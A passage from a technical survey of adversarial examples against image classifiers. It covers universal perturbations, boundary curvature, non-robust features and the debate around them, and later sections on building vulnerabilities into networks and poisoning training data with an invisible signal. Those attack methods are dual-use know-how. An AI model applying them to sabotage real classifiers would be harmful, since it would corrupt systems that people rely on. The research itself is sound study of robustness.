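Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested each network's perturbation on the others, with the limit of 10 grey levels. The table gives fooling rates on the validation images:

| Network | Its own perturbation | CaffeNet's perturbation on this network | This network's perturbation on CaffeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | – | – |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 74.0% | 71.8% |
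| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 47.7% | 43.8% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 39.9% | 55.8% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 48.0% | 46.3% |

VGG-F is an eight-layer network similar in design to AlexNet, and perturbations transfer between it and CaffeNet far more successfully than between the deeper networks and CaffeNet. The VGG-16 and VGG-19 perturbations work better on CaffeNet than CaffeNet's do on them, which fits Su and colleagues' finding that perturbations made on these two networks transfer unusually well.

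CaffeNet's universal perturbation fools every other network on at least 39.9% of images, whereas the AlexNet perturbations in Rozsa and colleagues' test almost never transferred. Size probably explains part of this difference, since the universal perturbation changes values by up to 10 grey levels, far more than DeepFool's typical 0.16. Some labels also change easily, since random noise with an L2 norm of 2,000 changes CaffeNet's label for 10% of images. A perturbation limited to 10 grey levels per value can have an L2 norm of up to about 3,900.

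### Boundaries that face the same way

The shortest perturbation that takes a photograph to the decision boundary meets the boundary at right angles. Its direction is called the normal and shows which way the boundary faces near that photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed these perturbations for many validation images on CaffeNet, scaled each to length 1 and placed them side by side in a matrix.

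The singular values of this matrix measure how strongly the normals concentrate along a series of perpendicular directions. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals are parallel and only one singular value is above zero. If the normals pointed in random directions, the singular values would fall slowly. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, so a fairly small number of directions accounts for much of the orientation of its boundaries.

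To check that these directions matter, the team drew a random vector from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and scaled it to a norm of 2,000. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of a separate set of images, compared with 10% for noise drawn from all of pixel space.

The smaller space helps because a random vector in n dimensions typically has only 1/√n of its length along any one direction. In 154,587 dimensions, a random vector with a norm of 2,000 moves an image about 5 along the normal, while DeepFool's average distance to the boundary on AlexNet is 64. In a 100-dimensional space that contains the normal, a vector of the same norm moves the image about 200. That is far enough to cross a typical boundary, but a random vector points away from the nearest boundary about half the time, which would limit the fooling rate to around half. The algorithm does better because it chooses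 its direction instead of drawing it at random.

### What curvature adds

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) tried to develop a theory of these shared directions in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. They first assumed that the decision boundary near each photograph is flat. If the normals to these boundaries lie in an m-dimensional space, some fixed vector will change the label of most photographs when it is either added or subtracted, and the length of that vector grows with √m. They considered this only a partial explanation, because m is usually larger than the number of classes for deep networks, which makes the guaranteed perturbation too large.

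They then allowed the boundary to bend. Cut through pixel space along a plane that contains the normal and one direction v parallel to the boundary. In this plane the boundary is a curve, and its curvature says how sharply it bends at the point nearest the photograph. Let F be the difference between the two tied logits and H the matrix of F's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient of F changes from place to place. The curvature along v is:

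κ = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² · ‖∇F‖)

Positive curvature means that the boundary bends around the photograph. Suppose the boundary is 1 unit away and follows a circle with a radius of 10 units, with the photograph inside. A step in a direction v parallel to the nearest part of the boundary crosses the circle after about 4.4 units, and so does a step along −v. Neither would ever cross a flat boundary. If many photographs have positively curved boundaries along the same v, then v is a universal perturbation even if the normals to those boundaries are unrelated.

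The theorem assumes a space of m dimensions in which the boundary near almost every photograph has a curvature of at least κ along most directions. It guarantees a universal perturbation with a norm of roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, which can be small if κ is large. Length is measured here in units of the distance to the boundary.

The evidence for CaffeNet is visual. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted slices through its decision boundaries along a universal perturbation and found them strongly and positively curved, although the algorithm that built the perturbation doesn't use curvature. Slices along random directions were nearly flat. The researchers also computed a set of shared curved directions on CaffeNet and plotted VGG-16's decision boundaries along one of them. These boundaries were positively curved in most cases, which may help explain why universal perturbations transfer between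 networks.

The numerical test used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The team used only 100 training images to compute the directions in which the boundary curves most on average. Random vectors drawn from a small space of these directions fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of validation images, with a fifth of the norm that random noise would need. Vectors drawn from the space of normals did much worse.

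*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), by contrast, argues that decision boundaries are largely linear, because flat surfaces fit them well. Its perturbations, each made for a single category, fooled VGG-16 on 46% of images on average. The rate was below 20% for 77 ImageNet categories and above 80% for 37. The two views can be partly reconciled, because a boundary can be nearly flat along most directions and still curve strongly along a few.

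### How many directions are curved?

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) counted the directions in which the decision boundary curves for two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, LeNet and Network-in-Network (NiN). For each of 1,000 images, they found the nearest point on the boundary and computed the boundary's principal curvatures there, which are its curvatures along perpendicular directions chosen to capture the strongest bending first. The great majority of these curvatures were close to zero.

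They then took the most curved directions for 100 training images and extracted 200 shared directions from them. The boundaries near images they hadn't used were strongly curved along these directions too. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 200 directions make up 6.5% of its dimensions. The table shows what fraction of a vector's length remains after projection onto the 200 directions, which means keeping only the part that lies along them:

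| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Squaring these fractions gives shares of the squared norm. The 200 directions account for about 41% of a DeepFool perturbation on LeNet and 36% on NiN, compared with 6% of random noise. Over half of each perturbation computed for a single image therefore lies outside the shared directions.

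The boundaries near ordinary images also curve negatively on average, bending away from the image. This is consistent with the positive curvature along universal perturbations, because the average covers all directions and a few shared ones can curve the other way. Measured from an adversarial example just across the boundary, the same curvature has the opposite sign. Fawzi and colleagues used this difference to detect DeepFool perturbations, and on CaffeNet they recovered the original label for 88% of the perturbed ImageNet images. The CaffeNet result suggests that its boundaries have the same asymmetry, but doesn't show how many directions are curved. On GoogLeNet, detection became less accurate when they enlarged the perturbations.

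This work used CaffeNet mainly to test whether each category occupies one connected region of pixel space. The team took 1,000 pairs of images with the same predicted label and looked for a path between the two images in each pair along which the label never changed. They repeated the test with pairs in which one image was an adversarial example or perturbed random noise, and found a path every time. According to *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), the published version of this work, the paths were on average about 0.01% longer than a straight line.

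These paths are evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. An adversarial example that CaffeNet labels "puma" lies in the same region as real photographs of pumas. The evidence is not conclusive, because the team checked only closely spaced points along each path, and a thin gap could lie between two of them. The small hole that Liu and colleagues saw in VGG-16's "anemone fish" region doesn't contradict this evidence, since they looked at a two-dimensional slice, and areas that are separate in a slice may join outside it.

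### Do networks classify with the same directions?

So far the shared directions appear only as weak points. Jetley and colleagues asked whether the networks also need them to recognise ordinary images. For each category c, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take images that the network gives another label, and use DeepFool to move each one to its boundary with c.
2. At each boundary point, compute the second derivatives of the difference between the two logits.
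3. Average the resulting matrices over all the images.
4. Find the eigenvectors of the average. These are the principal directions, and their eigenvalues show how strongly, and with which sign, the boundary curves along them.

The boundaries of networks made of rectified units consist of flat pieces, so strictly speaking their curvature is zero except at the creases. As in the earlier curvature studies, the team estimated curvature from the change in gradients between nearby points, which smooths out the creases.

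Moving images along the most positively curved directions for a category pushed them into it, and moving them along the most negatively curved directions pushed them out. For an NiN trained on CIFAR-10, one such direction looks like faint diamond-shaped striping. Adding it to a picture of a deer makes the network label the picture "frog", and subtracting it has much the same effect. Jetley and colleagues suggest that the two effects are similar partly because contrast is often reversed in natural images. For example, a bird against a blue sky may be black or white.

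The "frog" score also rose in nearly the same way for very different images. It behaved roughly like a sum of two terms, one for the amount of the pattern in the image and one for everything else. This could explain why GoogLeNet's universal perturbation in the 2016 experiments sent most images to a few dominant labels, even though the algorithm wasn't designed to target any particular label. If a direction raises one category's score almost regardless of the image, we should expect dominant labels.

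Jetley and colleagues next tested how much accuracy depends on these directions by projecting the images onto a chosen set of directions and having the network classify the projected images. A small set of the most curved directions, whether their curvature was positive or negative, was often enough for accuracy close to the original. With the flattest directions, accuracy stayed low until the set spanned most of the space. Training and test accuracy rose together as the set included more of the most curved directions, so the networks' reliance on them isn't overfitting in the usual sense.

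They then projected DeepFool, gradient-sign and universal perturbations onto the same sets of directions. All three had more of their length in the sets that gave higher accuracy. The directions the networks relied on most for classification were also the ones the attacks used most.

This evidence comes from networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories). One of the networks was an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, the team replaced the curvature calculation with a simpler one. They computed DeepFool perturbations for many images, placed them in a matrix and used its singular vectors as the directions.

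| Experiment | MNIST and CIFAR networks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from boundary curvature | yes | no |
| Share of each attack in those directions | yes | no |
| Accuracy on images projected onto singular vectors of DeepFool perturbations | yes | yes, with perturbations reduced to 100 x 100 and 120 x 120 pixels |
| Resizing of perturbed images | no | yes, on AlexNet |

On ImageNet, as on the smaller datasets, accuracy stayed far higher on images limited to the leading singular vectors than on images limited to the same number of trailing ones. This is a weaker test than the one based on curvature because the directions come from the attack itself. It can show that the attack's main directions are useful for classification, but not that independently chosen directions are useful for both attack and classification. Reducing the perturbations to 100 x 100 pixels before the analysis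 also removes their finest detail.

### Resizing photographs for AlexNet

If attacks and classification depend on the same directions, removing some of those directions from the image should weaken both. Jetley and colleagues did this with AlexNet by shrinking images and enlarging them again, which discards fine detail. Besides the 200-pixel version, they tried smaller sizes, measured accuracy on unperturbed images and multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by up to ten.

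| Reduced to (pixels a side) | Accuracy without perturbation | Mean norm of perturbation after resizing | Fooling rate | Fooling rate, perturbation x 5 | Fooling rate, perturbation x 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.75% | 63.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 53.19 | 32.75% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 46.86 | 35.55% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 41.92 | 36.15% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
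| 100 | 48.10% | 37.98 | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

As a defence, reducing the images to 100 pixels a side lowers the fooling rate from 100% to 41.65%, but it also lowers accuracy by 9.65 points. Multiplying the original perturbation by ten raises the fooling rate to 88.30%, and the perturbation's norm after resizing is still only about 1.5% of the image's. When Jetley and colleagues limited DeepFool to the directions that survive resizing, it found smaller perturbations that fooled AlexNet on the resized images.

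The fooling rate for the unmultiplied perturbation rises from 32.75% to 41.65% as the images get smaller, even though less of the perturbation survives. This is probably because the fooling rate counts every changed label, including changes that resizing alone would have caused. At 100 pixels, resizing lowers accuracy on unperturbed images by 9.65 points, so it must change at least that percentage of their labels, and it probably also exchanges some wrong labels for other wrong ones. Between 200 and 100 pixels, accuracy drops by 7.7 points and the fooling rate rises by 8.9. The perturbation itself therefore fooled AlexNet on fewer than 41.65% of the 100-pixel images. The result for the tenfold perturbation also includes some label changes caused by resizing.

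The norms also show that AlexNet's accuracy depends less on fine detail than its vulnerability does. At 100 pixels, the network keeps 83% of its accuracy, while the perturbation keeps about 35% of its squared norm. Vulnerability depends only partly on fine detail, though, because random noise would keep about 19% of its squared norm, and the enlarged perturbation still works.

### Universal perturbations as dominant features

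Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, studied universal perturbations by comparing logits rather than by analysing boundaries or curvature. They fed a network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, then measured the correlation (from −1 to 1) between the resulting lists of 1,000 logits. The input whose logits correlate more strongly with those of the sum contributes more to the network's output for the sum.

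They first checked the method on VGG-19 by adding the two images in each of 1,000 random ImageNet pairs. In 445 cases, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two images. The image with the higher correlation supplied the label in 96% of these cases.

Zhang and colleagues next added a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" to a photograph. VGG-19's logits for the sum correlated strongly with its logits for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the photograph. With an untargeted universal perturbation, the correlation was also stronger for the perturbation than for the photograph, but the difference was less clear. They concluded that a universal perturbation consists of features that dominate the network's response, while the photograph acts like noise.

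Perturbations fitted to one image gave the opposite result. The network mislabeled the perturbed photograph, but the logits still resembled those for the original photograph more than those for the perturbation alone. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that AlexNet's response to such a perturbation alone doesn't predict its effect on the photograph. An image-specific perturbation seems to work only in combination with its image, so findings about universal perturbations may not apply to the smallest attacks.

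If the photograph is only background, the attacker shouldn't need photographs from ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues tested this on AlexNet with perturbations limited to 10 grey levels. A "sea lion" perturbation built using photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset, changed AlexNet's label for 90.45% of ImageNet images and produced "sea lion" for 49.61%. Photographs of scenes worked almost as well, averaging 90.0% and 42.6% over eight target categories. An untargeted perturbation built from ImageNet photographs changed the label for 96.17% of images. Plain white images and random noise worked less well as backgrounds, so photographs contribute something that noise doesn't.

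A perturbation that acts as a feature of its target class for one network may not do so for another. AlexNet's "sea lion" perturbation changed the labels of 47 to 60% of images on GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. But those networks classified only 0.01 to 0.13% of images as "sea lion", about the rate expected from choosing randomly among 1,000 labels. Zhang and colleagues point out patterns like sea lions in their perturbations, but whatever in this one leads AlexNet to predict "sea lion" does not have that effect on the other networks. The exception was VGG-19's perturbation, which made the closely related VGG-16 predict the target label for 44.53% of images.

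### Is the link between accuracy and vulnerability necessary?

Jetley and colleagues concluded that a network's accuracy and its vulnerability come from the same directions, so suppressing its response to them must reduce accuracy. Part of this is true of any classifier, because a change along a direction that doesn't affect the logits can't alter the label. Every successful attack therefore has to use directions to which the network responds.

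But a network can respond strongly to a direction that doesn't improve its accuracy. In the boundary-tilting example, removing the heavily weighted but useless value would make the classifier about 100 times harder to fool without reducing its accuracy. In the projection experiments, however, removing the directions that the attacks used most also reduced the networks' accuracy. This is evidence against useless directions being the main source of weakness in these networks, though the resizing results don't rule out that they play a part on AlexNet.

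The experiments don't show that every accurate network must be vulnerable. Jetley and colleagues projected the test images but did not retrain the network. A network that learned to use certain directions will fail when they are removed, even if a different network could classify the same images from what remains. The researchers would have had to train new networks on the projected images to show that the directions are indispensable.

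Networks that share directions can still differ in how large a perturbation it takes to fool them. For example, two networks can use the same pattern to recognise a frog, but one may change its answer after a much smaller change in that pattern. When Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to different sets of directions, its perturbations were smallest in the sets where the projected images were still recognisable to people. They took this to mean that networks are vulnerable because of how they respond to the features, not because the features are available. If so, a network that combined the same features differently might be accurate and harder to fool.

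Simple changes to training made the network only slightly less vulnerable to universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more rounds with universal perturbations added to half of the images. The fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the procedure brought no further improvement. In their 2017 analysis, they attributed this limited effect to the space of curved directions, which contains many universal perturbations besides the ten used in training.

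*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter, both between ordinary test images and near adversarial examples. Compared with normally trained networks, the flattening was greater in directions found by an attack than in random ones. The strong curvature along vulnerable directions therefore comes at least partly from ordinary training. However, adversarially trained networks usually lose some accuracy on unperturbed photographs, so flatter boundaries don't yet show that a network can stop relying on these directions without becoming less accurate.

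## Predictive patterns in the data that people do not use

Jetley and colleagues found that networks classify ordinary images largely with the same directions that attacks exploit. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that this overlap comes from patterns in the training photographs that predict the label but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. People don't use these patterns, but training only for accuracy does not keep a network from using them.

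### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature, for Ilyas and colleagues, is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it looks. They scale every feature to have an average of zero and a variance of one over the dataset. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the definitions are:

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ.
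- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the average of y · f(x + δ) is at least γ even when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

Suppose an image has only two values. In class +1, the first value averages 1 and the second averages 0.05. In class −1, the averages are −1 and −0.05. The values are independent and normally distributed around these averages, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. Either value alone is enough to classify 84% of images correctly, and after scaling, both have a usefulness of 0.71.

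If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.1, the usefulness of the first value falls only to 0.64, so it is a robust feature. The second value is a useful, non-robust feature. Its usefulness falls to −0.71, so it points to the wrong class as strongly as it pointed to the right one without the attack.

### From the data to the attack

The argument has three premises: the data contain useful, non-robust features, training for accuracy makes a network rely on them, and attacks reverse them. All three hold in the two-value example. The most accurate classifier there weights each value by its average divided by its variance:

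score = x₁ + 20 · x₂

This classifier labels 92% of images correctly. It gives the second value 20 times the weight of the first because the second varies so little. An attacker limited to an L2 change of 0.1 puts nearly all of it into the second value and cuts accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing.

Dropping the second value here would reduce accuracy from 92% to 84% because it predicts the label, unlike the heavily weighted value in Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting example.

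Ilyas and colleagues analysed what adversarial training does to data of this kind. The classifier still learns the correct averages, but it acts as if each value varied more than it does. If v is a value's true variance, the variance it learns is:

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

The term 1/λ grows with the size of the perturbations used in training, at least while they are small. With 1/λ at 0.1, the learned variance of the first value rises from 1 to 1.19, and that of the second from 0.0025 to 0.117. The second value's weight is then only half the first's. This classifier gets 85% of ordinary images right, 7 points less than the other classifier, but it still gets 82% right under the attack that reduced the other to guessing. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the loss of accuracy depends on the data.

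### A training set without the fragile patterns

Nobody can list the features of real photographs one by one, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network as a filter. They built a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. Show it a training image and record the values in its last layer before the logits.
3. Take a different training image at random and adjust its pixels until the network produces nearly the same values for it.
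4. Add the adjusted image to the new training set, with the label of the image from step 2.

What remains of the randomly chosen image can't predict the new label on average, so the useful patterns in the new set should be mainly those that the adversarially trained network responds to. The team then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test images, without a perturbation and under attacks with two L2 limits:

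| Training method and images | No perturbation | L2 limit 0.25 | L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 corresponds to a typical change of 2.3 grey levels per value in a CIFAR-10 image. Against perturbations half that size, replacing the training images raised accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% with the same training method.

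In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the same team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) used this result to argue against explanations that attribute the vulnerability to a single part of the usual method, such as batch normalisation. Their networks had batch normalisation and were still fairly robust after training on the new images. Such a component may still make a network more vulnerable, but whether it does depends on the data.

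The robustness is only partial, however. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested networks trained on robustified CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks. Accuracy was 12.37% when the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 grey levels. Under an L2 attack, randomly flipping, shifting and recolouring the images during training raised accuracy from 8.24% to 20.76%.

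### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The robustified set tests what happens when the fragile patterns are gone. Ilyas and colleagues also built sets in which the fragile patterns are the only useful guide to the correct labels:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image.
3. Perturb the image until the network gives it the target label. For this they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds a size limit, here an L2 norm of 0.5.
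4. Store the perturbed image with the target label.

To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, such as a clear photograph of a cat with the label "deer". A new network is trained only on these pictures and then tested on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one would learn nothing from them about real deer.

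In one version the target class was random, and so occasionally correct. In the other it was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". The second version is the harder test because what a person sees in the pictures is misleading, so a network that learned the visible shape of a cat would call real cats deer.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
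| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, the new networks reached 55% accuracy with random targets and 44% with next-class targets. Guessing gives about 10%, so the networks had learned a good deal about the real classes from pictures that seem to show other classes.

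On Restricted ImageNet, perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 3, close to the 2.6 of the 2013 attack on AlexNet. This dataset groups 203 of ImageNet's categories into nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, birds and insects, but 118 of the 203 are dogs. If the test set has the same number of images from each category, 58% of it is dogs, and the accuracies mostly reflect how well the network recognises dogs. The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

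Ilyas and colleagues also checked whether the next-class network had learned the misleading labels, by counting "deer" as the right answer for a cat. Its accuracy by this count was 16.2%, well below the 43.7% for the true labels. When they computed the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network's accuracy was 65.5% on the shifted labels and 5.8% on the true ones. So when perturbations of the same size do not change the fragile patterns, the new network learns from what is visible in the images.

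The relabelling results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial perturbations exploit only overfitting, since overfitted patterns wouldn't help with new photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, reaches the same conclusion. It suggests that people may miss the patterns because their eyesight is too coarse, or because they can't take in fine patterns spread over a whole picture. People can pick up on some of what networks respond to, though. In experiments the study describes, people had to choose which label a computer would give an adversarial image, and did much better than chance on most of the images.

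### Transfer through shared patterns

If the fragile patterns are properties of the data, networks with different weights and designs can learn them from separate samples of similar photographs. A perturbation that reverses such a pattern for one network then reverses it for another too. This would explain why, in the 2013 experiments, enlarged perturbations could fool an MNIST network trained on entirely different images of digits.

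Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by training five architectures on the next-class images, whose perturbations they had computed on a ResNet-50. If an architecture learns the same fragile patterns as the ResNet-50, it should do well on real photographs after this training, and the ResNet-50's perturbations should easily fool ordinary networks of that architecture. Accuracy on real photographs and the success rate of the perturbations did rise together across the architectures, for both untargeted and targeted attacks.

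The test is indirect because it doesn't vary the patterns themselves, and it has only five data points, one for each architecture. Architectures that resemble a ResNet-50 in other ways might also score highly on both measures.

### Adversarial examples without useful patterns

Other researchers examined these claims in the online journal Distill. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial examples that fool one network without containing patterns that others could learn. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target of the attack and ten more from different starting weights. Each step of his attack reduces the sum of two losses:

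loss of the attacked network for the wrong label + average loss of the other ten for the correct label

The first term moves the image towards the wrong label on the attacked network. The second keeps the other ten networks correct, which should remove whatever the networks have in common. Nakkiran then measured how often the target label carried over to a freshly trained ResNet-18, and repeated the next-class experiment with his perturbations:

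| Attack | Target label on a new network | New network trained on the examples: true labels | New network trained on the examples: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack made the attacked network output the target label at least 98.6% of the time, but the perturbations almost never transferred to other networks. A network trained on the perturbed images learned to associate their visible content with the misleading labels. He concluded that the usual attacks find features, but that there are also many adversarial examples that are merely errors of one network.

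Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their thesis requires only that some do, because a network would then still be vulnerable after its errors were removed. They added that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between useful features and transfer, since a new network learned nothing about the true labels from the perturbations that didn't transfer.

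The reply is sound on the point it addresses, but Nakkiran's figures also weaken another of the team's arguments. They had argued that a network can prefer fragile patterns to visible ones, because theirs followed the fragile patterns 43.7% of the time and the visible ones 16.2%. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary L-infinity PGD, the new network followed the visible content more often, 40.4% of the time against 23.7% for the fragile patterns. His perturbations were larger (up to 8 grey levels, or an L2 norm of 2.5) and his networks smaller, so the preference evidently depends on the set-up.

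Nakkiran's perturbations may also contain features. The second term in his attack rewards any change that increases the ten networks' confidence in the correct class, so it may add fragile patterns of that class. These patterns would help a new network learn the shifted labels.

He also built a dataset whose classes have no fragile patterns. Every image is nearly all black or nearly all white, with pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white even when an attacker changes every pixel value by 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after one pass through the data. But once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 changed its answer on almost all test images. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to make its output change steeply between very similar images.

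ImageNet has far fewer plainly wrong labels, but each photograph has only one label, even when it shows several objects. Fitting such labels could have a similar effect.

### Other ways to explain the relabelling result

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, proposed that the new network might learn from faint traces of robust features. For example, a robust feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random target labels, the pictures labelled "cat" are an even mix of the two animals, so the feature at first averages zero among them. The attack moves each picture slightly towards its target and may raise the average to 0.1. A new network can learn this small but consistent difference and use it on real cats, where the feature has its full strength. Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy obtained with a randomly labelled set to this leakage.

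Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the next-class version to exclude this leakage. In that version, the feature stays near +1 in every picture of a cat, whatever the picture's new label, and a small perturbation can't reverse it. Leakage therefore can't explain the 43.7%, but it makes 63.3% a poor measure of how much a network can learn from the fragile patterns alone.

Eric Wallace, another participant, suggested that the new network copies the old one, because the labels are the old network's predictions. The team agreed that the new network learns the old one's features, but argued that this can help on real photographs only if those features are useful. They also pointed out that the labels on Nakkiran's perturbed images matched the attacked network's predictions just as closely, yet a new network trained on those images learned almost nothing about the true classes.

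The formal definitions are weaker than the experiments. Nakkiran objected that under them, every dataset has non-robust features, since for any robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all ordinary data. In Tanay and Griffin's two-value example, the whole score x₁ + 100 · x₂ counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although the fragile part, x₂, is only noise. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow this, but point out that such a feature would fail the relabelling test, because the attack would reverse only the noise and a new network would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong label.

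### Do the patterns help under other training objectives?

A pattern may predict labels and still be of little use for anything else. Li and colleagues therefore tested non-robust features with three training methods that don't use labels:

- Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image.
- Masked-image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches.
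- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise that the researchers have added.

Li and colleagues trained networks by three methods and by ordinary training with labels. They used robustified images and images made with an ordinarily trained filter, which contain mainly non-robust features. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal values and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method was 0.791 with the robustified images and 0.307 with the non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method and not real features.

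Adversarial examples also transferred well between three architectures that had all learned from labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Part of this gap comes from the choice of attack. When Li and colleagues attacked the contrastive objective in its usual form, the accuracy of a classifier built on the contrastive network fell from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which only pushed the network's output for the perturbed image away from its output for the original, cut accuracy to 33.2%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between training methods is not absolute.

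The experiment used images from the control version of the robustified set, not the relabelled images, so it doesn't overturn the relabelling result. The finding also matters less for AlexNet than the title suggests, because AlexNet learned from labels and so had a reason to learn even patterns that help only in that kind of training. The finding counts mainly against the broader claim that these patterns carry information about the objects in the photographs.

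### Vulnerabilities built in on purpose

Ilyas and colleagues link a network's vulnerability to patterns that improve its accuracy. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a network can have one without the other. They took networks that were fairly hard to fool and made them vulnerable without reducing their accuracy.

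The simplest case uses the top left pixel of MNIST digits, which is always black. Tanay and colleagues added one unit to each hidden layer of a network to carry this pixel's value p forward, and then added k · p to the logit for "0". Ordinary digits have p = 0, so the network's outputs for them don't change. With a large k, a barely visible change to that pixel makes the network classify any digit as a 0.

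Real photographs hardly vary along some directions in pixel space. For a network trained on photographs of house numbers, researchers found the 32 directions with the least variation and changed the first layer's weights so that it responded strongly to them. Accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median L2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool the network fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

They also created a vulnerability by altering the training data. They took a picture of an apple, kept only the part along the directions that account for the last 0.5% of the variation in CIFAR-10, and added this invisible signal to some training images, all with the same target label. With half the images altered, networks averaged 94.9% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 95.2% for a clean network, but misclassified images containing the signal. The attack still worked when only one image in a thousand carried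 the signal, but lost much of its effect at one in ten thousand.

Tanay and colleagues concluded that the features an attack changes need not be the ones a network uses on natural images. The rewritten weights support this, because the network does not use the added directions to classify ordinary photographs. The apple signal, by contrast, does predict the label in the altered training images. It supports the second premise of Ilyas and colleagues' argument, that training picks up any predictive pattern, however faint or rare. Neither experiment establishes how often ordinary training creates a vulnerability unrelated to accuracy.

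The relabelling result also implies that an attacker could sabotage training without changing any labels. Nakkiran pointed out that the attacker could perturb every CIFAR-10 training image towards the next class and keep its correct label. Cat images perturbed towards deer, for example, would teach the network that the fragile patterns of deer mean "cat". Using the 43.7% figure, he calculated that the network would give real photographs the previous class's label at that rate.

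### How much of this applies to AlexNet?

Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran, and Li and colleagues did not run the relabelling experiment on AlexNet or on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Ilyas and colleagues used Restricted ImageNet because adversarial training on the full dataset is difficult and takes a lot of compute. This explains the choice for the robustified set but not for the relabelled one, which can be made by attacking an ordinary network.

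The closest evidence on AlexNet itself comes from Engstrom and colleagues, who measured how sensitive single layers of ImageNet-trained networks are:

R = average largest change in a layer's output under a small perturbation / average distance between the layer's outputs for two different images

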